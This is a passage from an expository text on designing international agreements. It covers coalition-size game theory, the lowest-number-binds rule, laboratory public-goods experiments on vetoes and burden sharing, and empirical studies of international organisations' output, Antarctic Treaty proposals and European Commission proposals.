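A country can do better still by signing and then breaking its promise. If the other three choose 4 as agreed and it chooses 1, total effort is 13. The cheating country gains 26, less 1 for its own effort, which leaves it with 25. The other three get 10 each. A country does better by cheating than by staying out because the others choose their effort expecting all four to do their part.

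### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

A group of three is stable in this example if we assume, as is usual, that a country stays when it is indifferent. A member that left would net 11 as an outsider to a group of two, the same as it nets by staying.

The limit of three does not depend on there being four countries. Suppose a group has *k* members and one leaves. Its own effort falls from *k* to 1, which saves it *k*² − 1. Total effort falls by *k* − 1 because of its own cut, and by another *k* − 1 because each of the remaining members now does one unit less. At 2 per unit, the country loses 4(*k* − 1) in benefits. It stays only if this loss is at least as large as the saving:

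4(*k* − 1) ≥ *k*² − 1 = (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)

Dividing both sides by *k* − 1 leaves 4 ≥ *k* + 1, so *k* can be at most 3.

If 190 countries had these payoffs, three of them would make an effort of 3 each and the rest an effort of 1 each. Total effort would be 196, compared with 190 without any agreement and 36,100 at the joint optimum.

The economist Scott Barrett and others reached this pessimistic result in the early 1990s. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, shows that the limit stays at three even if some countries find it more costly than others to begin contributing. He also points out that some real coalitions are much larger, and that the number can change considerably if the cost and benefit curves are different. The more a coalition achieves, the more an outsider gains from it without contributing, and this general reason for the result is more robust than the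 number itself. Arce and Sandler note Barrett's related finding that governments are most likely to agree on the treaties that improve matters least.

One possible response is to ask less of each member. Dannenberg and colleagues discuss a proposal by Finus and Maus in which members provide only part of the effort that would be best for the group. Suppose ten countries have the payoffs of the four-country example, and a treaty requires each member to provide half of the group's best effort. Six countries can form a stable group, each with an effort of 3. A treaty requiring the full amount would also get an effort of 3 from each member, but only three countries would form a stable group. Total effort is 22 under the modest treaty, compared with 16 under the full one. If the theory is right, a drafter who insists on the most ambitious text can end up with less total effort.

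### Making each consent decisive

Another approach is to keep the ambitious text and change what happens when a country refuses it. Suppose the draft in the four-country example says that no duties apply until all four have joined. Each country then expects 7 from staying out, instead of 19, and 16 from joining, so it joins.

That calculation assumes that the other three would drop the agreement, but they may not want to once one country has refused to join. They net 11 each if they go ahead without it and 7 each if they give up. Even if they dropped the agreement, they could sign a new one among themselves the next day. A government that foresees this can refuse to join and still hope for 19.

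The threat can work even if the holdout is not certain that the others will carry it out. If the holdout puts the chance that they will go ahead anyway at *s*, staying out yields 7 + 12*s* on average. Joining yields 16, which is better as long as *s* is below three-quarters. The three may also have good reason to wait. If the situation repeats every year, each of them loses 4 in the first year by refusing to go ahead, but gains 5 in every later year if the refusal brings the fourth country in.

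A drafting body can write the clause and perhaps make a separate deal among the three look like a breach of faith, but it cannot stop them from making one. A treaty may also reduce the 19 directly by imposing losses on outsiders, as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty did.

None of this changes the 25 that a country can get by signing and then cheating. The clause has already served its purpose by then, and the country can cheat without withholding its consent from anything. The loss of future cooperation may deter it. Suppose a government values next year at a fraction *d* of this year, and the others permanently return to an effort of 1 once they detect a breach. Harstad shows that the chance of detection must then be at least 1/*d* − 1 for the government to gain nothing by cheating.

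In the four-country example, a government that breaks its promise gains 9 in the first year and, if the others find out, loses 9 in each later year. If detection is certain, a government keeps its promise when it values next year at least half as much as this year. If the others notice only one breach in four, it must value next year at least 80 per cent as much. A draft that provides for inspections can therefore improve compliance even if it contains no penalties, as long as the governments would stop cooperating after they detected a breach.

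### Letting the lowest offer bind everyone

A draft that fixes the effort at 4 requires somebody to know that 4 is the right number. Under the *smallest common denominator rule*, each member instead names a minimum contribution. The lowest one named binds all members, though any member may do more.

With four identical countries, the rule leads to the joint optimum. To see why, start with what each country nets when the same minimum binds all four and nobody does more:

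| Binding minimum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain of each country | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

With a binding minimum of *m*, each country nets 8*m* − *m*², which rises until *m* is 4 and then falls. A minimum below 1 makes no difference, since every country would choose an effort of 1 anyway.

A country deciding what number to name doesn't know what the other three will name, but only the lowest of their numbers can affect it.

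If the lowest number named by the other countries is 4 or less, naming 4 leaves the binding minimum unchanged. The country cannot raise that minimum by naming a higher number, and naming a number lower than the others did would only move the minimum further from 4. If the lowest of the other numbers is above 4, say 5, naming 4 brings the minimum down to 4, the level the country prefers.

So whatever the others do, the country never does better by naming a number other than 4, and in some cases it does worse with any other number. Game theorists call such a choice *weakly dominant*. The same reasoning applies to all four countries, so they all name 4, and 4 becomes the binding minimum. No country wants to do more, because at 4 a further unit costs it about 8 and brings it only 2, so each country does exactly 4, which is the joint optimum.

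The rule removes the temptation to offer less. Without it, a country that offers one unit less saves the cost of that unit and still benefits from everything the others provide. Under the rule, its lower offer also reduces what each of the other three countries provides by one unit.

But the countries can still get stuck. If two or more of them name 2, no single country can raise the minimum, so none gains by changing its number alone, though a country would lose nothing by naming 4. Dannenberg and colleagues show that any lower minimum can persist in this way. A draft could serve as a focal point. If the secretariat suggests 4, each country has a reason to expect the others to name it too, and no reason of its own to name less.

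The rule does not bind countries that refuse to take part. If every group that forms names its own best number, the coalition shrinks to three again. It can include everyone if the countries expect all smaller groups to name only 1, the level that each would choose without an agreement. Leaving then brings a country 7 instead of 19. This expectation is consistent, because one member of a group of three cannot raise the minimum if the other two name 1. But all three would be better off if they all named 3, so they have a strong motive to change this. Dannenberg and colleagues tested the rule in the laboratory, with both compulsory and voluntary participation.

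The proof also assumes that countries comply with the minimum once it is set. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that each country could deposit a bond large enough to cover the minimum it names. The organisers would immediately return whatever exceeded the binding minimum, and return the rest once the country had done its part. In the four-country example, a country at the joint optimum gains 9 more by cheating than by complying, so a deposit worth more than 9 would deter it even if the countries never dealt with each other again.

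### Unequal countries

Suppose three of the four countries still gain 2 per unit of effort, but the fourth gains only 1, with the same costs as before. When a minimum *m* above 1 binds everyone, the fourth country has a net gain of 4*m* − *m*², which is highest when *m* is 2. It names 2, and that minimum binds the other three, although they would prefer 4. They are free to do more, but none of them gains by doing so alone.

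A unit of effort is now worth 7 to the four countries together, so the joint optimum is an effort of 3.5 each, which would bring a combined net gain of 49. Under the rule, each country makes an effort of 2, and the combined net gain is 40. That is still more than the 21.25 they gain without an agreement, when three countries choose 1 and the fourth chooses 0.5.

The fourth country would veto a text that required 3.5 of everyone, because it would net only 1.75, compared with 3.25 if there were no agreement. The other three could compensate it and still come out ahead. Moving from the smallest common denominator rule to the optimum would raise each of their net benefits from 12 to 15.75, a combined gain of 11.25, and lower the fourth's by 2.25. The rule doesn't allow for such a payment, since each country names only one number.

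Differences in cost cause another problem. If effort is twice as costly in one country as in the others, the cheapest way to reach a given total is for that country to do half as much as each of the others. A common minimum rules this out unless the others volunteer to do more. Dannenberg and colleagues mention differences in wealth and cost as possible reasons why such rules have produced weak agreements in practice, even though they work well among equals.

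### Paying before taking sides

In the four-country example, everyone wants more of the shared benefit. Often, though, some governments want the joint action and others want to prevent it. *Abiding by the Vote*, which Schneider and Slantchev published in *International Organization* in 2013, gives the example of the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified crops. Each side used money and influence to win over other countries. The United States threatened to withdraw aid from African countries that restricted imports of these crops, and the EU paid for projects there to offset the possible loss of aid.

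In Schneider and Slantchev's model, each member has one unit of resources and can spend it for or against an action. The action succeeds if spending in favour exceeds spending against by a fixed amount. Members first hold a non-binding vote, but this doesn't help if they face the decision only once. If supporters spend just enough for the action to succeed, a single opponent can block it, and if they spend more than that, each supporter has a reason to spend less. With at least one opponent, no equilibrium ensures that the action takes place.

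Members who meet repeatedly can enforce the result of a vote by threatening to end all cooperation, but only if they care a great deal about the future. In one of the paper's examples, members must value the next period at more than 80 per cent of the present one, even when each has a 75 per cent chance of supporting any given action.

The alternative is to hire an agent. Members pay in before they know whether they will support or oppose the next action. They then vote, and the agent carries out the action if enough members are in favour. Otherwise it returns the money minus a fee. The agent has no special knowledge and doesn't care about the outcome.

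Suppose there are 20 members, the action costs 11, the fee is half a per cent of each member's resources, and the members set the threshold at 12 votes. Each member pays in about 0.68, which leaves the agent with roughly 13.5 after its fee. If exactly 12 vote yes, the eight opponents have about 2.5 left between them. Even if they spend all of it against the action, the agent still has a margin of 11, enough to cover the action. If only 11 vote yes, the agent returns the money, and the supporters together have slightly less than 11, too little to act without the others. Neither side can overturn the vote, so members don't need to threaten each other.

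To provide this security, the agent must deter opponents by spending more than the action itself requires. Members still prefer the arrangement to doing nothing if each has at least a 40 per cent chance of being a supporter. If the chance is higher, they may accept a fee of 40 per cent of their resources.

Unanimity would also protect members from actions they oppose, but it would prevent nearly all action. If each of the 20 members has a 75 per cent chance of being in favour, at least 12 will support an action about 96 per cent of the time, and all 20 only about 0.3 per cent. Schneider and Slantchev conclude that unanimity is not the best rule for any of the organisations they examine. Maggi and Morelli view unanimity more favourably, but in their model the action needs everyone to take part, whereas here it needs only enough resources.

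Unlike a drafting body, the agent holds the members' money and spends it when a majority says so, so governments have pooled authority as well as delegated it. Schneider and Slantchev see multilateral aid organisations such as the World Bank as the nearest real example, but acknowledge that none fits the model completely. They assume that members are equally rich and equally likely to support an action. A government that expects to be in the minority most of the time would have less reason to pay in.

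A secretariat without funds can copy only the timing, by proposing general rules before governments know which of them will bear the costs. Once they know, a government that dislikes its share can stop contributing, and the secretariat has no money to go ahead without that government.

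## Laboratory experiments on proposals and vetoes

In theory, the smallest common denominator rule works because each country can name the best number without risk. People may not notice this, so Dannenberg and colleagues tested the rule in 2009 with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg. They compared it with voluntary giving and with coalitions whose members had fixed duties.

### Ten players and a shared pot

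The students played in groups of ten that stayed together for ten paid rounds. In each round, each player chose a contribution between 0 and 100. Contributing *q* cost the player *q*² points, and every unit contributed brought each of the ten players 10 points. Players who care only about their own points contribute 5 whatever the others do, and if all ten do so, each earns 475 points. If all ten contribute 50, each earns 2,500, the most they can achieve together. Each student received one euro for every 100 points earned in one randomly chosen round.

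In ten groups, players contributed whatever they chose. In thirty others, players first decided whether to join a coalition, and those who stayed out could still contribute any amount. Ten of these thirty groups had "full duties", under which each member had to contribute 5 times the number of members, the best amount for the coalition as a whole. Ten had "half duties", which required half as much. In the other ten, members learned how many had joined, each proposed a minimum contribution, and all of them had to contribute at least the lowest amount proposed. In the last ten groups, this minimum rule applied to all ten players, and nobody could stay out.

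| Rule | Average contribution | Average coalition size | Share of possible gain, all rounds | Share of possible gain, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary giving | 12.3 | – | 21% | 12% |
| Coalition, full duties | 12.1 | 3.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Coalition, half duties | 8.5 | 3.2 | 12% | 11% |
| Coalition, lowest number binds | 14.8 | 5.1 | 29% | 24% |
| Everyone, lowest number binds | 22.1 | – | 47% | 58% |

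The possible gain is the difference between 475 and 2,500 points. With full duties, coalitions had only slightly more than the three members that theory predicts. With half duties, theory predicts six members, but on average only 3.2 players joined. Halving the duties did not attract more members, so this first laboratory test did not support the case for modest treaties.

Coalitions grew when members could set their own terms. Joining was less risky under this rule, because a player who saw that few others had joined could still name a low minimum. Members did name low minimums, and the larger the coalition, the further its minimum fell short of what would have been best for its members. Players were less likely to join after a round with a demanding minimum.

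When the lowest number any player named became the minimum contribution for everyone, the benefit appeared slowly. In the first five rounds, players contributed 16.8 on average, hardly more than the 15.7 under voluntary giving. In the last five, they contributed 27.5, while voluntary giving had fallen to 8.9. Some groups gradually reached the optimum of 50, but others stayed well below it because some of their players kept naming low numbers. Players gave more than the minimum in about 60 per cent of their decisions, but not by enough to bring the average near 50.

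Under this rule, the average group achieved little more than half of the possible gain, even in the last five rounds. Dannenberg and colleagues write that groups often came close to the optimum, but that is true only of the best groups. The evidence is also fairly thin, with only ten groups per rule. Group averages over all ten rounds were higher under the rule than under voluntary giving, and the difference is significant at the 10 per cent level, which means that chance alone would produce such a large difference in up to one experiment in ten.

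*Fundraising through Competition* (Orzen, 2008) had already tested a version of the rule with groups of four, which reached fully efficient outcomes towards the end. Group size may explain part of the contrast. If one person in ten stubbornly names a low number, 66 per cent of groups of four contain no such person, but only 35 per cent of groups of ten do. A group of 190 governments would almost certainly contain at least one. Comparing two separate experiments cannot show how much of the difference is due to size, but a rule that binds everyone to the lowest number clearly gets riskier as more members take part.

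### Unequal benefits

When players are equal, the obvious way to share the work is for each to do the same amount. Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *The impact of burden sharing rules*, studied groups in which some members gained more than others from the shared pot. Each group had four players, who had 20 tokens each. Every token put in the pot returned 0.7 tokens to each of two players and 0.3 to each of the other two. The group therefore received two tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor got back less than one. The experiment covered 83 groups over ten paid rounds.

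Twelve groups gave voluntarily. The others used the lowest-number rule with different ways of dividing the contributions. Under equal contributions, the same minimum applied to all four players, who named either an amount per person or a total for the group. Under separate minimums, each pair of similar players set a minimum for itself only. Under equal payoffs, the players named a total, and a formula assigned 45 per cent of it to each high-benefit player and 5 per cent to each low-benefit player. Each token in the pot returned 0.7 to a high-benefit player, who contributed 0.45 of it, and 0.3 to a low-benefit player, who contributed 0.05, so every player gained 0.25. The table shows average earnings in the last five rounds.

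| Rule | Low-benefit players | High-benefit players | All players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary giving | 22.7 | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Equal contributions, amount per person | 21.9 | 30.9 | 26.4 |
| Equal contributions, group total | 22.1 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Separate minimums | 24.5 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Equal payoffs | 28.5 | 31.3 | 29.9 |

In theory, equal contributions should have done best. If everyone gives one more token, a low-benefit player gives up 1 token and gets back 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so even that player gains from a higher minimum. If the players contributed all 80 tokens, low-benefit players would earn 24 each and high-benefit players 56. The equal-payoff formula works only until the high-benefit players run out of tokens. At that point the total is about 44 and everyone earns about 31.

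But groups with equal contributions fell far short of 80 tokens. When players named an amount per person, they asked for an average of about 11 tokens in the last five rounds, but the lowest number averaged only 4.9. If all four players give one more token each, a low-benefit player gains 0.2 and a high-benefit player gains 1.8. Kesternich and colleagues suggest that some low-benefit players may have named small numbers because they disliked this inequality or hoped that the others would volunteer more.

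Separate minimums, which resemble small agreements among similar countries, did not solve the problem. The two high-benefit players would both have gained by agreeing to give all their tokens, but they gave only half on average. When payoffs were equal, they gave 16.4 of their 20 tokens.

Kesternich and colleagues conclude that equal payoffs were best for both types of player. The advantage is clear for low-benefit players. High-benefit players earned slightly more in one of the equal-contribution versions (32.1) than with equal payoffs (31.3), but the difference is not statistically significant. For treaty drafters, this means that a formula with a lower theoretical maximum can achieve more if the least enthusiastic members have a reason to ask for a high total.

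### Voting on how to share the work

The researchers chose the formula in that experiment, but governments have to agree on one themselves. Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm (2017) added this step in *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games*. Each group had three players, who started with 20, 30 and 40 tokens. Every token put in the pot earned each player 0.6 tokens. If nobody contributed, the players kept an average of 30 tokens, and if they all contributed everything, each earned 54.

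Before the ten paid rounds, 60 groups voted on whether to divide the contributions equally, in proportion to each player's tokens, or so as to equalise payoffs. They had three ballots and could not talk. Groups that failed to agree had to rely on voluntary giving. Twenty-eight of the 29 groups that decided by majority reached agreement, compared with 18 of the 31 that needed unanimity.

If players had voted at random, 99 per cent of groups would have agreed under majority rule but only 30 per cent under unanimity. The real groups agreed more often than that under unanimity, partly because the richest players gave way. In the first ballot, 61 per cent of them voted for equal contributions, which suited them best. By the third, 24 per cent did, and 57 per cent voted for proportional contributions, a compromise between the other two options.

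An outside drafter might have helped the 13 groups that failed under unanimity. Once the first ballot had shown each player's position, the drafter could have proposed the proportional rule to all three players at once. Without a drafter, each player had to guess what the others would vote for next, and the group could fail even if all three were willing to compromise.

Players in groups that voted but failed to reach agreement earned an average of 36.5 tokens over all ten rounds, compared with 44.0 in 15 other groups that relied on voluntary giving from the start. The failed vote may have soured relations, or the groups that failed to agree may have had more uncooperative members to begin with. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

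Across both voting rules, the groups that voted averaged 46.6 tokens per player, including those that failed to agree. If each way of sharing earned players the same under either rule, the published figures imply averages of roughly 49 tokens under majority rule and 44 under unanimity. On that estimate, groups that needed unanimity did no better on average than groups that never voted, because the gains of those that agreed only offset the losses of those that did not.

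### Blocking a treaty and blocking a pledge

Unanimity looks much better in an experiment from Karlsruhe. In *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014) gave each of five players 25 units of money, which they could contribute toward a group target. Nobody knew the target in advance, and it was equally likely to be any whole number from 16 to 24. If the group fell short, every player lost 10 units.

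In 32 groups, the five players voted on plans that listed everyone's contribution. If all five voted for the same plan within ten ballots, it became binding. Otherwise, nobody contributed anything. Half of these groups voted on the whole plan at once and half settled the total before dividing it, but this made little difference. In another 16 groups, the players did not vote and made separate contributions in each of ten rounds.

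When all players had the same costs, 15 of 16 groups with a vote reached the target. Only two of the eight groups without a vote reached it in their last round, when their total contribution averaged 5.2. When costs differed between players, 14 of 16 groups reached the target with a vote and six of eight without one, a difference that is not statistically significant. So the vote clearly helped players with equal costs, but the evidence is much weaker for players with different costs, who resemble governments more closely.

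Equal groups also agreed faster. When groups voted on the whole plan at once, six of eight equal groups needed only one or two ballots, compared with one of eight unequal groups. The cheapest plan for an unequal group was for the two low-cost players to do most of the work, but no group chose it. One unequal group contributed nothing, and the other 15 divided the work so that all five players ended up with the same or almost the same amount. Nobody wanted to block these equal splits, and they reduced the group's expected total earnings only slightly, from 104.6 to at most 101.

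Unanimity had the opposite effect in a Cologne experiment reported in *Restraining free-riders* (Sauermann and Glassmann 2014). Four parties each received 20 points in each of 15 rounds, and every point a party put into a shared pot returned half a point to each of the four. Each party was one student in some sessions and a team of three in others. The teams decided how much to contribute either by majority or by unanimity.

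Individuals contributed 13.2 points on average, teams that decided by majority 12.8, and teams that decided by unanimity 10.4. Both kinds of team began at almost the same level, but contributions fell quickly under unanimity. Sauermann and Glassmann argue that selfish people tend to be more stubborn, which helps them more if they have a veto. The votes partly support this. Only the middle member's first vote had a significant influence on the team's decision under majority rule, while the least generous member's vote also mattered under unanimity.

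The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Over all 15 rounds, the differences among the three types of party are not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of team is significant only at the 10 per cent level, even after excluding the last three rounds, when contributions collapsed everywhere. Sauermann and Glassmann also acknowledge that an earlier shared-resource experiment by Gillet and colleagues found teams less cooperative under majority rule than under unanimity.

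The two experiments differed in which decisions a veto could block. In Karlsruhe, the vote settled what all five players would do, so nobody could refuse and still benefit from the others' contributions. A player who blocked an equal plan to contribute 24 ended up with 15 units of money instead of 20.2, because the group then missed its target. In Cologne, each team voted only on its own contribution. When a stubborn member got the team to contribute one point less, each member gained half a point, and the other three teams' contributions for that round stayed the same.

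The procedure in Cologne also favoured stubborn members. Teams voted until they agreed, so a member could hold out until the others gave in. Unanimous decisions took 5.7 ballots on average. In Karlsruhe, by contrast, everyone lost money if ten ballots failed.

A treaty that sets every country's duties and takes effect only if all accept it resembles the Karlsruhe vote. When each government announces its own contribution, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a veto inside a cabinet or governing coalition works more like the one in Cologne. A drafting body may therefore achieve more by writing a joint plan than by collecting separate national pledges, provided that the members would actually go without an agreement if one of them refused.

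Collective decisions can protect cooperation without requiring unanimity. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) let groups decide whether to link trade to a shared benefit. Under the link, contributors would put tariffs on those who did not contribute. In some groups, one vote in favour was enough to introduce the link. In others, it took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest. Players tried the link less often when it needed more votes, but they were then more likely to coordinate, and their groups did better overall.

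### Advice from an outsider

In all these experiments, either the participants wrote the proposals or the researchers fixed the options before play began. None included an outsider who could recommend a number and then offer a compromise if the first vote failed. The experiments therefore do not test a drafting body directly, but their payoffs show where its advice would be easiest to follow.

Suppose an outsider advises each player in one of the ten-player groups in Magdeburg to contribute 50, but nine of them stay at 5. Under voluntary giving, a tenth player who follows the advice loses 1,550 points instead of earning 475. Under the lowest-number rule, the tenth player can name 50 without earning any less, because the minimum is still 5 and nobody has to contribute more.

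Recommendations should therefore help more when members mainly need to coordinate than when each gains by free-riding. Under the lowest-number rule, a recommendation could also help groups raise their numbers faster than the Magdeburg groups, which took several rounds, but it would not help against a player who knowingly keeps naming a low number.

### Outside the laboratory

The experimenters' computers enforced every agreement. In Magdeburg, a player bound by a minimum of 50 could not enter a smaller contribution. Dannenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by McEvoy and colleagues in which coalition members could break their promises but could also pay for an outside enforcer. Contrary to theory, paying for enforcement reduced average contributions. Feige and colleagues warn that agreement may be harder to reach if the vote is non-binding and followed by voluntary contributions.

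The students in the Magdeburg experiment joined a coalition before they knew its terms and could not leave afterwards. Treaties, however, often need ratification, in which a parliament or other national body approves what the negotiators have signed. Governments normally see the final text before they ratify it, so a treaty can lose members even after all the negotiators have accepted it. This could make a demanding minimum harder to sustain, since the students were already less willing to join after a round with strict terms.

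Domestic politics can also change what a treaty achieves. Spycher and Winkler (2022), in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, model countries whose leaders or voters appoint someone to set emissions. If countries first join a treaty that requires members to count only half of the damage they do to one another, each then appoints an official who cares twice as much about the environment as those making the appointment. This offsets the treaty's modest terms, so the coalition stays as small as under a demanding treaty. If countries instead appoint these officials first and let them decide about membership too, all countries can join and reach the best joint result. These results are theoretical and assume identical countries that know exactly what their officials want. Even so, a drafter who sees only the negotiators' instructions could misjudge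 how a modest text would work.

The experiments also gave every participant the same formal power. In the burden-sharing vote, the player with 40 tokens had one vote and one veto, just like the player with 20, and could not offer the others money or threaten to cut off their trade. A large government can do both before a vote, and may have less to lose than its partners if the talks fail.

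## Which proposals international organisations adopt

Laboratory researchers can give every group the same payoffs and change only the rules. Researchers who study international organisations lack this control, but they can observe real governments, and many organisations have published their decisions for decades. Sommerer and colleagues used these records to see whether 30 organisations produced more decisions after their rules changed between 1980 and 2011. Half of the organisations are global and half are regional, and half have one main task while the rest deal with many subjects.

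The count for each organisation covers the decisions of its main intergovernmental body, such as the Council of the EU, and excludes documents that secretariats or committees issue on their own. A binding rule and a declaration each count as one decision. The totals range from several hundred a year in the EU to about a dozen in the International Whaling Commission, which deals with far fewer subjects.

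Because such totals are hard to compare, Sommerer and colleagues measured each organisation against its own past. Their short-term index compares a year's output with the previous three years, and their long-term index compares it with the average of all earlier years. A value of 1 on either index means no change. Both indices use logarithms to dampen large swings, so a rise of 0.1 does not mean 10 per cent more decisions.

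The indices treat more decisions as a sign that an organisation is working better. Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge that this would be wrong if governments split one decision into five to appear more active. They defend the assumption with two cases in which organisations adopted less when their members were more divided. The UN Security Council adopted more in the 1990s, when the great powers vetoed less, and the WTO adopted less as its members failed to agree on the Doha Round of trade talks.

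### Majority voting, officials and outside groups

Sommerer and colleagues scored each organisation every year for pooling, delegation and access. Access means the right of outside groups, such as charities, business associations and scientific bodies, to observe meetings, speak at them or even vote. The table shows how the indices change when a score rises from its lower quartile (a quarter of the scores are below it) to its upper quartile (a quarter are above it). The long-term figure for delegation is calculated from their published estimates.

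| Feature | Rise in score | Change in short-term index | Change in long-term index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.12 to 0.37 | No clear change | +0.14 |
| Delegation | 0.08 to 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Access for outside groups | 0.17 to 0.74 | No clear change | No clear change |

Only pooling raises output by itself, as expected from the voting models. When the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting, the EU's pooling score rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Its long-term index then rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, which corresponds to about 120 decisions. However, one year in one organisation is weak evidence.

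Majority voting can take time to raise output. In the short term, an increase in pooling raises output only in organisations that already use majority voting a good deal. In the published estimates, the turning point is a score of about 0.36, close to the upper quartile. Below that, output tends to fall at first.

Governments may choose to give up their vetoes when they already expect to agree. Sommerer and colleagues try to account for this, partly by measuring how similarly members vote at the UN, but UN votes are only a rough guide to what governments want from, say, a fisheries body. The result for pooling is also statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for both events that affected all organisations in a particular year and lasting differences between organisations. There are good reasons to include both, so this weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it.

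The result for delegation surprised Sommerer and colleagues, who had expected officials to make agreement easier. They calculate, for example, that the Whaling Commission would have passed four resolutions in 1991 instead of six if its delegation score had risen from the lower quartile to the upper one. They suggest this is because governments spend time and money watching officials who may have aims of their own. Another possible explanation is that officials take decisions that governments used to take, although Sommerer and colleagues found no significant effect on governments' output when they looked separately at officials' power to take final decisions. The causation may also run the other way, with governments turning to officials when they are already stuck.

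The delegation score is hard to apply to drafting bodies, mainly because it covers much more than drafting. It combines officials' roles in setting the agenda, taking final decisions and settling disputes, across six areas that include budgets, policy and the admission of new members. Having a court can therefore raise an organisation's score even if its secretariat drafts nothing. When the roles are scored separately, agenda-setting, the one closest to drafting, is associated with lower output in the short term, and only dispute settlement has a significant effect in the long term.

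Organisations that start with almost no delegation may be an exception. APEC's output grew in the mid-1990s, and the output of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic grouping, grew around 2005, when each began to build up administrative staff. These are only two cases, but they resemble a new network of governments more closely than the EU does.

Access for outside groups matters mainly when combined with majority voting. If access rises from its lower to its upper quartile, the long-term index falls by 0.17 where pooling is lowest and rises by 0.24 where it is highest. Outside groups can supply expertise and local knowledge, but where every government has a veto, any one of them can block what the groups contribute. The Organization of American States gave outside groups more access in 1997, but its output indices rose only after it extended majority voting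 in 2002.

Sommerer and colleagues also find that delegation works better where outside groups have more access. They suggest that a secretariat can use these groups as allies for its proposals, or to report on governments that break the rules. But in most organisations, access only reduces the loss of output associated with delegation. By their estimates, the rise in delegation shown in the table lowers the short-term index by 0.15 where access is at its lower quartile and by 0.05 where it is at its upper quartile. Delegation raises output only where access is higher still. When they split delegation into its parts, they find this pattern only for dispute settlement, and only weakly. The pattern therefore offers little support for the idea that outside allies help a drafter get its texts adopted.

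Organisations also tend to change several rules at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each change contributed. More than two-thirds of the reforms in the data altered at least two of the three features, and more than half altered all three.

### What passes by consensus in Antarctica

An organisation's output can fall because governments reject more proposals or because they receive fewer. To tell which, researchers need to know what happened to each proposal, and they can often find this in the records of the Antarctic Treaty meetings. Any Consultative Party, a country with full decision-making rights, can block a substantive decision at these meetings. Van Elteren and Kleshnina, whose model of consensus allows members to stand aside, examined 1,595 working papers submitted between 1991 and 2025.

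Most of these papers were reports or had titles that did not fit the comparison. Among the rest, 366 had outcomes clear enough to use. Of these, 276 proposed revising an existing arrangement, such as the management plan for a protected site, and 90 proposed a new one. The table shows what happened at the meeting each paper was submitted to. A formal instrument is a text that the meeting adopts as a Measure, Decision or Resolution.

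| Outcome | Revisions | New arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted as a formal instrument | 220 (80%) | 34 (38%) |
| Agreed without a formal instrument | 11 (4%) | 22 (24%) |
| Noted | 2 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Deferred or referred elsewhere | 37 (13%) | 27 (30%) |
| Not agreed | 6 (2%) | 6 (7%) |

The gap between the adoption rates for revisions (80 per cent) and new proposals (38 per cent) exaggerates how much harder it is to agree on something new. Nearly all the revisions proposed a formal instrument, but only 58 of the 90 new proposals did. Among the papers that proposed one, the meeting adopted 85 per cent of revisions and 59 per cent of new proposals. After adjusting for subject, period and the route by which papers reached the meeting, van Elteren and Kleshnina estimate the gap between all revisions and all new proposals at 28 percentage points instead of 42.

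Many of the remaining proposals needed only a little more time. Among proposals that sought an instrument and could be followed for two more meetings, 97 per cent of revisions and 83 per cent of new arrangements had led to one. The adjusted gap is 10 percentage points, but under two other ways of matching papers to later instruments, it is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that new arrangements take longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail more often in the end.

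A proposal that passes later may also be smaller than the original. In 2022, China and Russia objected to a plan to merge and expand two protected marine areas. The United States went back to the original areas and left out the top 20 metres of water, and the treaty meeting adopted the plan in 2024. But shrinking a proposal does not always get it adopted. In the related commission that manages the region's fisheries, supporters of protected areas off East Antarctica had cut their proposal from seven areas to three by 2015, and it was still a draft in 2025.

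Revisions pass more easily, possibly because they ask for only a small change to something every member has already accepted. In 2025, China jointly proposed a revised plan for an emperor penguin colony at Amanda Bay, which the meeting adopted, but China still opposed special protection for the species as a whole. Unlike a failed new proposal, which adds no protection, a failed revision can leave the old plan in force.

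The difference may also have more mundane explanations. Many management plans come up for review on a fixed schedule, so their revision may be routine. And governments can revise only arrangements they have already adopted, which means they were once able to reach consensus on the subject. New proposals include subjects on which they may never reach it.

These figures are evidence of how proposals fare under consensus, but they cannot show whether a secretariat's independent officials would have written more acceptable ones. The proposers that van Elteren and Kleshnina name are governments, such as Australia and China for the Amanda Bay plan. The Antarctic Treaty had no permanent secretariat until 2004, more than a decade after the first papers in the sample.

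### Why the Commission looks so successful

The European Commission offers a more direct test of a drafter because it writes proposals under both voting rules. The Council can adopt most EU laws by majority but needs unanimity for tax laws. If vetoes hold the Commission back, one might expect governments to adopt its tax proposals less often and more slowly than its other proposals.

Häge and Toshkov report in *Anticipating Resistance* that governments adopt all but about one in twenty Commission proposals. The figure comes from a 2006 study by König and colleagues, so it predates the Lisbon Treaty and is not a guide to the present rate. It also combines proposals that needed unanimity with proposals that did not.

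A high success rate could mean that the Commission is good at getting its way, or that it proposes only what it expects governments to accept. This is a *selection problem*, because the proposals that reach a vote are not a fair sample of the laws the Commission wants.

Success rates can be badly misleading if the Commission proposes only what it expects to pass. Suppose, as an invented example, that it has 100 ideas for product standards, which the Council adopts by majority, and 100 for taxes, which require unanimity. The Council would accept 60 of the ideas on standards and 20 of those on taxes. If the Commission proposes all 200, its success rates are 60 and 20 per cent. If it knows which ideas will pass and proposes only those, its success rate is 100 per cent in both fields, although governments have in effect stopped 40 ideas on standards and 80 on taxes.

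Ideas that the Commission drops early are hard to count, so Häge and Toshkov tested the argument indirectly. If the Commission anticipates resistance, it should propose more when the governments whose votes it needs are keener on European integration. Häge and Toshkov counted the Commission's proposals for directives, which are EU laws that member states must write into their own law, in each half-year from 1976 to 2003. The Commission typically made about 26 per half-year.

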